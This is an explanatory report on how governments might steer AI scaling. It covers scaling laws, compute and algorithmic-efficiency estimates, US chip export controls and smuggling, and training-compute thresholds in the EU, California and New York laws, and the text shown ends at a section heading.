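# Steering the scaling of AI through government and institutional capacity

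## What drives the scaling of AI, and what would it mean to steer it?

Scaling AI means making AI systems more capable by putting more resources into building them. Since about 2010, developers have trained each generation of leading systems with far more computing power than the last, more text and images, and better methods, and the systems have improved fairly steadily. Private companies do most of this work and pay for it. Several governments now try to influence it, because the same systems write software, help with research and find security holes in other people's computers. Steering AI means deliberately changing the speed, direction or distribution of its development from what the market would produce. Whether that is possible depends on what makes AI systems better and on what public bodies can get done.

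### Compute, data and algorithms

Compute, data, and algorithms are the three inputs that drive progress in frontier models (the most capable at a given time), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts. Compute is the computing power that trains or runs a model, or the chips that supply it. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Data is the internet text, images, and synthetic material (generated by other software) that the model learns from. Algorithms are the model's design and the procedure for training it.

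Pretraining combines the inputs. A language model is essentially a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training software feeds the model text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This process repeats trillions of times. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

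### What a scaling law says

Researchers call the average prediction error the loss. As a developer adds parameters, data and compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a measured formula for that curve. A common form is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. Researchers find the other constants by training many smaller models and fitting the curve to the results.

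Much of the economics of AI follows from the small size of the exponents α and β. If α is 0.3, which is close to published values, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the middle term, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Steady improvement therefore requires spending to grow by multiples. Enlarging the model alone is also not enough, because the term containing D does not shrink until the developer finds more text to train on.

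The curve gives a developer some idea of what a large model will be like before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls loss an excellent research tool for this sort of forecasting. But a scaling law doesn't show which abilities appear at which level of loss, and abilities can grow while loss stays the same. For example, after Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models in November 2026, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the training that follows pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

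Pretraining progress has since sped up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the same data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he grants that OpenAI's test set is small.

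### Counting training compute

A rule of thumb gives the compute that pretraining takes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic inside the model. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

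6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 18 days for this.

For comparison, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is under sixteen times as much as the example. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave this figure in a statement reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needs.

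The rule doesn't count the compute used for reinforcement learning, for failed runs and experiments, or for a model's reasoning when someone uses it. It also understates the compute behind any model that learned by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, because it leaves out the stronger model's compute.

### Effective compute and how fast it grows

Two developers with identical chips can end up with very different models if one has better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for that difference: how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

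effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method reaches the same result with half the FLOP, effective compute has doubled without anybody buying a chip.

Estimates of how fast AI computing power is growing depend on what is measured. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was around sixfold. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while developers devote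 a rising share of the world's chips to each run, or spend more months on it, so the fivefold trend cannot continue indefinitely. Measuring raw computing power also understates what newer chips can do for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

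Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, since nobody sells it by the unit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a model that gives each AI system a single capability number, C. They then related that number to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls about sixfold a year (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

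The range around that central estimate runs from no gain to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Two of the LLaMA families imply yearly gains of 4- and 5-fold, and the third implies 20-fold, a figure the researchers themselves distrust. An older estimate, one of four listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the necessary compute halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

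At the central estimates, chips grow 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 6-fold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. Using the ends of Ho and colleagues' range, that growth could be anywhere from 2.5-fold to 125-fold. The effect of halting growth in physical compute matters more to a government. Ho and colleagues put the recent trend at 0.55 capability units a year, and estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute were fixed. Freezing training compute might therefore remove a little under half of the yearly gain.

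A cap on compute might well slow algorithmic progress too, because the two are not really independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the historical gain from better algorithms to changes whose value grows with scale. At 2023 levels of compute, moving from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) brought a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data added 3.7-fold, and innovations that help equally at every scale added just 2.6-fold. If training runs had stayed small, the transformer would have brought a much smaller gain, and a cap on compute could limit the gains from later inventions in the same way. How much this matters now is unsettled. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI that improves its own software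 could accelerate without more hardware. He accepts that scale-dependence would slow this but guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

### Speed, direction and distribution

People often mean different things by steering AI. Some mean controlling its speed, which is the focus of the laboratories' recent proposals. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits on measures such as loss, with each promising not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan also wants shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One is that a limit on pretraining loss would not restrict reinforcement learning, which greatly improved OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2.

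Direction concerns which AI gets built, and for what. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that developers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that make workers better at their jobs. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) summarises his argument, including his phrase "so-so automation" for technology that is good enough to adopt but does little for productivity. A government that agreed with Acemoglu might be content with the pace of AI and still want a different mix of products.

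Distribution is about who has the means to build AI and who gains from it. The means are now very unevenly spread. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, worries that other countries may use AI everywhere while controlling none of the finance, infrastructure or technology it depends on.

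A single policy can affect all of these at once, and not always in the way its sponsors want. If a government buys chips for its universities, for example, it widens access and may shift research toward subjects that companies neglect, but it also adds to the total effort going into AI, which if anything speeds up its development.

### What a government has to work with

Institutional capacity is the staff, money, legal authority, information and independence that let a public body carry out its decisions. Staff means people who can design a test of a frontier model or read the records of a training run. Money pays for them and for the compute they use, and the public body must compete for both with companies that can spend heavily. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the facilities around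 it in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Legal authority is the power to demand documents, refuse a licence or impose a fine. Independence means that neither the companies under supervision nor a minister can dictate the findings.

Steering the scaling of AI requires information about it, a need that is easy to overlook. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and widespread overestimates of Claude's compute lasted until Anthropic chose to correct them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public three further measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. All of this is voluntary,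 so a regulator that relies on it knows only what companies decide to share.

Strength in one part of capacity does not easily make up for weakness in another. For example, an agency with the legal power to demand training records will learn little from them if nobody on its staff can interpret them.

Governments have four levers, and each reaches the inputs at a different point.

| Lever | Input it acts on | Who holds it | What it could change |
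|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: export controls (licences for sending chips abroad), legal duties above a set amount of training compute, publicly funded computing | Compute | Chip makers, cloud companies, large developers | Speed; distribution between countries and between companies and researchers |
| Data: copyright and privacy rules, release of public records | Data | Publishers, online platforms, public agencies, individuals; developers hold the collections they have already made | Direction, through the languages and subjects a model learns; to some extent speed |
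| Evaluation: structured testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | None directly; it acts on the trained model, and so on where developers put their research effort | Developers hold the models and the methods | Direction, toward stronger safeguards; speed, if release has to wait for results |
| Procurement: government purchasing of AI | The revenue that pays for all three inputs | Government departments hold the budgets; developers decide how to spend the income | Direction, through the features that public buyers require; distribution among suppliers |

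Governments can influence algorithms only indirectly, through the compute that researchers use for experiments or the tests that their models have to pass. Yet by central estimates, algorithmic efficiency is growing faster than the supply of chips. Policymakers focus most on compute, partly because chips are physical objects and so are easier to track than files or ideas.

### Two starting views

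On one view, scaling follows from policy choices, because developers get capital, chips, electricity and data under rules that governments wrote, and different rules would have produced a different path. Harré draws on Acemoglu's work with James Robinson to suggest that early decisions about regulation and deployment may determine for a long time who benefits from AI. Herrera argues similarly that whoever controls finance and infrastructure shapes the direction of innovation and the terms on which everyone else gets access, and that an arrangement becomes hard to undo once organisations have built their routines around it. He therefore wants governance to act early, as a capacity for steering, though he says his framework is conceptual and untested on data. Anthropic, itself a developer, remarks that it would expect its own measurements to shift if there were coordination on pacing the frontier.

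The opposing view is that competition makes scaling hard to alter, whatever any one government or company prefers. One reason to think so is that, in Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models in late 2025 came from several companies and were within about 0.2 capability units of one another. That gap is four to five months of progress at the trend rate. A company that paused for half a year while its rivals carried on could fall from first in that group to behind the last, and its investors and customers would notice. Spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and it is difficult for either to stop first.

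The disagreement is sharpest over what happens when one government acts alone. If policy sets the path of AI scaling, a well-chosen rule changes that path, and the change tends to last because companies and investors build around it. But if competition sets the path, developers elsewhere take up whatever one country holds back, so the rule mainly changes who leads.

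## How does control of chips work, and has it slowed anyone?

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The policy is a good test of what one government can do by restricting an input to AI, because it has run for four years and outsiders have measured some of its effects.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or methods

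The usual case for governing AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues that compute has four properties that help a regulator. It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count chips and operations. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating several steps.

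Of these properties, quantifiability is the one that is overstated. Chips are easy for their owners to count but hard for outsiders to count, as the overestimates of Claude's compute showed.

A government can use its control of compute to learn who is building advanced AI. For example, cloud companies could report large training runs, or an international registry could record who owns each AI chip. A government can also influence allocation by steering compute toward some projects or countries and away from others. Export controls are mainly a tool for allocating compute between countries. Control of compute can also strengthen enforcement. Manufacturers could limit how many chips work together, or a risky training run could require the consent of several parties. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these mechanisms would be desirable. They also warn that controls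 threaten privacy and commercial secrets, concentrate power, and give targeted countries a reason to evade them or build their own supply.

### From design to data centre

Several companies handle a chip before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips and has them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project the pattern using light. The densest chips need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. Firms such as Supermicro and Dell then build servers, and cloud companies install them and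 rent them out.

A state can intervene at nearly every step in the chip supply chain. It can refuse to license exports of finished chips, stop a rival from buying lithography machines or memory, require foundries to identify the real customer behind an order, or require data centres to check their tenants. Most of these steps take place outside the United States, but US law covers many of them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule subjects a product made abroad to US licensing if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment, as advanced chip factories generally do.

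How soon a control takes effect depends on which step of chip production it targets. Withholding finished chips works at once, but chips already delivered keep running. Withholding lithography machines has little effect on this year's supply but can limit a country's chip output for a decade.

### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered equipment for making advanced chips, and chips above set levels of processing power and speed of data transfer between chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), issued that December, revised the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment again and added limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

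The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 16,000. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US export limits. The H20 has roughly 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but fast memory, and memory speed often matters more when a trained model is answering users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work, and estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence for them too.

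By then the policy had begun to swing back and forth. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have sorted every country into tiers with different access to chips and controlled the export of some trained models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework. In July it lifted the H20 restriction, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 the administration agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue.

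The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law in January. The Bureau now reviews license applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States, and may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, but may test only a sample. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but the Institute for Progress found that its generation still powered 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order the chip, and then could do so only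 for certain institutions and uses.

Policy tightened again later in 2026. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling exporters that they still needed a licence to supply companies with headquarters in China, wherever those companies operate. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends licensing to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned buyers. The rule makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to show a foundry that their orders are harmless, and formally repeals most of the 2025 framework.

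The licensing agency did not write this rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The agency must still interpret the rule and process the applications.

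### Checking customers and locating chips

Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could generally rent one abroad without breaking US law. Export law covers goods more readily than services, so the new rule restricts rentals by controlling exports of the chips themselves. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. At the speed assumed in the last section, 750 H100s would take about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model in that section's example, so the limit allows ordinary business use but not a competitive training run.

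To stay within the limit, a data centre must check its customers much as banks do, finding out who is renting, where that company has its headquarters, who ultimately owns it and how much compute it uses. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Recommender systems for shops and social media are exempt. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

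A customer can get around the checks by hiding behind a front company, or by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers. Scattered chips are poorly suited to training one large model, which needs fast links between them, but they work well enough for running models or for small experiments. According to *No Red Flags*, an analysis of the chip trade by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), Chinese companies may also still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

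Location verification would test whether a chip is still where its licence allows it to be. The chip holds a secret key. A trusted server nearby sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with the key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Real networks are slower, which makes the distance estimate rougher. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. The method cannot find a disconnected chip, though inspectors would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped answering.

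Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's count of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Regular signals from each chip would have revealed such a gap much earlier. The chip registry proposed by Sastry and colleagues would complement those signals by recording where every chip should be.

### China's supply of chips

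Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make roughly 6 million. Each Huawei chip is about one-seventh as fast as a leading Nvidia chip. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, so that a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5. The fuller report from Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia, or as high as 6% at the extremes of the researchers' ranges.

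Controls on the earlier steps of the supply chain account for much of Huawei's lag behind Nvidia. SMIC, Huawei's foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Memory is the tighter limit for now. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, much of it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

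These totals come from models of the supply chain. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) instead uses satellite images to study a single site in Inner Mongolia. Computers turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much power the computers below can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all, and three of them showed signs of operation, such as turning fans. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's estimated sales that the three held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

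Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Even at the top of the range, it would have only about an eighth. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, so that is not the constraint.

Huawei's chips can handle serious AI work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart,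 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). The data centre would be about as powerful as Horinger and would take half of the roughly 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei can make in 2026.

So the controls have slowed China's accumulation of compute, probably by a lot. In the last section's terms, the evidence shows an effect on distribution but very little on the overall speed of AI. The January rule forbids sales to China that would delay American orders, a condition that makes sense only if chips are scarce. When chips are scarce, those Nvidia cannot sell in China go to other buyers, and the world's total hardly changes.

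### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and exceeds the roughly 460,000 that ChinaTalk counts as legal purchases from foreign suppliers.

The researchers made the estimate in two ways. They first added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The researchers discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. Separately, they multiplied the number of black-market dealers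 in China by the volume each was likely to sell. The first method gave a central estimate of 530,000 and the second gave 700,000.

Each method gives a very wide range, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk, were somewhat lower, but they aren't independent checks because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI borrowed from the Center's model.

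Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues find a far bigger mismatch with Taiwan, from which China reports 75 times more server imports than Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap could be innocent, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records its first destination, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. Their better evidence is that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost. They conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but the total is partly based on data they share only with paying clients.

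Prices also suggest that the controls have some effect even when chips get past them. In one alleged case, chips that the manufacturer priced at about $50 million sold in China for $103 million, and in another the markup was just over a quarter. Buyers would not pay such premiums if they could easily get the same chips legally. Since the November rule, the routes around the controls may be narrowing. Nanos and colleagues cite a press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

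### Do the controls build up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and so create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Some evidence supports this. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%, that domestic companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, and that Beijing is pressing data centres to buy them. Hart puts China's planned investment in computing capacity at $532 billion over five years and says that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that a smaller firm, Iluvatar CoreX, has published tests in which its new chip outperforms Nvidia's H200 on selected measures.

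Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would have wanted its own chips even without them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that China seeks sovereignty over every layer of the technology. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing kept the chips out.

A second reply seems to me the more persuasive one.

Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeds supply. Extra demand cannot raise Huawei's output much while memory and lithography limit production, and the United States restricts both. The controls on equipment therefore slow the switch to domestic chips that the controls on chips encourage.

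Selling China more Nvidia chips would therefore mostly add to the country's compute, with little loss to Huawei in the short run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The article overstates Huawei's weakness, however, when it claims that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output.

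The critics' case is stronger over the longer run. Sales protected from foreign competition pay for factories and research, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. It still expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years until at least 2030, assuming SMIC still lacks advanced lithography machines.

### Is compute the right thing to control?

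Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, dispute the premise that an AI system's danger is proportional to the compute that went into it. Some military uses need nothing like a frontier model. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, on small processors about 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train software that identifies radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie add that Chinese companies trained leading language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules of the time.

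Sastry and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their approach, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. A targeting model that runs on a cheap processor is a reason to have other safeguards, but it does not show that broad abilities, such as finding security holes in many kinds of software, need little compute. The DeepSeek example is also ambiguous. Better methods stretch a limited supply of chips, but they also help a rival with more chips, and the chips that complied with the controls were themselves powerful.

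Gupta and Reddie also argue that because Washington never defined the harm the controls should prevent, it had no standard of evidence to meet before changing them, and a security rule became a matter for commercial bargaining. The record since 2025 supports this argument. The H200 chip went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case approval with a revenue share attached, and the Bureau justified the change by citing the need to maintain American leadership in AI.

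One proposal is to define "weaponization" by a system's intended use and demonstrated abilities, and to keep testing for those abilities with regularly updated benchmarks. Such tests could help a government decide where to set chip limits. But they could hardly replace the limits, because a licensing officer has to rule on a shipment before anyone has trained a model on the chips, and a foreign developer has no duty to submit the finished model for testing.

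## Can rules triggered by training compute keep up with the technology?

Export licences control who gets chips. Several governments also regulate the companies that use them to train AI, and most of these laws rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has extra duties. The laws set this threshold as a fixed number, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

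### Why legislators chose training compute

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, preferably before developers build them. Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance because they have to budget for it, but nobody can test the model until it exists or count its users until it is released. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that this timing limits what a law can require. A developer that learns only after release that a law covers its model cannot go back and handle the training data differently.

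Compute thresholds also exempt small developers from the rules. At the speed assumed in the first section, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. Both amounts are far more than a university group would spend. Other fields of law also use size thresholds. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for example, face closer supervision than smaller ones.

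*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives a further reason why legislators tied rules to training compute. Scaling laws roughly predicted how capable a model would be from the resources that went into it, and only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs. A regulator could therefore watch those companies and leave everyone else alone.

### The thresholds as they stand

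| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
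| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; further duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same compute and revenue figures, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

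In the EU, crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest it, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In doing so, it may consider the model's size, training data, energy use and test results, or whether it has at least 10,000 business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold. Caputo nevertheless expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the rest of the definition is vague. The Act covers models that show "significant generality", and it is hard to say whether an old model such as GPT-2 would qualify. An office with few staff will tend to rely on the threshold because it is the only part of the definition that gives a clear answer.

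California's law requires less of developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce information for later policy, and it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

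### A fixed number goes wrong in two directions

Suppose that a legislature is worried about some capability, such as designing cyberattacks, and that it now takes a training run of 10^26 FLOP to produce it. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the central estimate from the first section, then two years later the same capability needs only:

10^26 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below every general threshold in the table. The compute needed for the capability would fall below the American threshold almost at once and below the European one after about 15 months. Under the older estimate of 2.7-fold a year, the requirement would still be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, which is above the EU threshold.

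The sixfold figure comes from frontier models and may overstate the gain for smaller training runs, because many improvements help most at large scale. If so, the compute needed to reach a given capability would take longer to fall below the threshold.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, a developer that trains with 10^26 FLOP today will use 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. A legislature therefore has to keep raising its threshold if it wants to cover only the leading companies, but keep lowering it if it wants to cover a fixed level of capability. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 900.

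Where people want to set a threshold often depends on which of these aims they have in mind. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating every model above 10^25 FLOP as frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks is right that cost will not keep startups below the threshold, because a well-funded one can already afford $14 million. But if the frontier models of two years ago were dangerous enough to regulate, being behind the leaders does not make a startup's new model of the same ability any safer.

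### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

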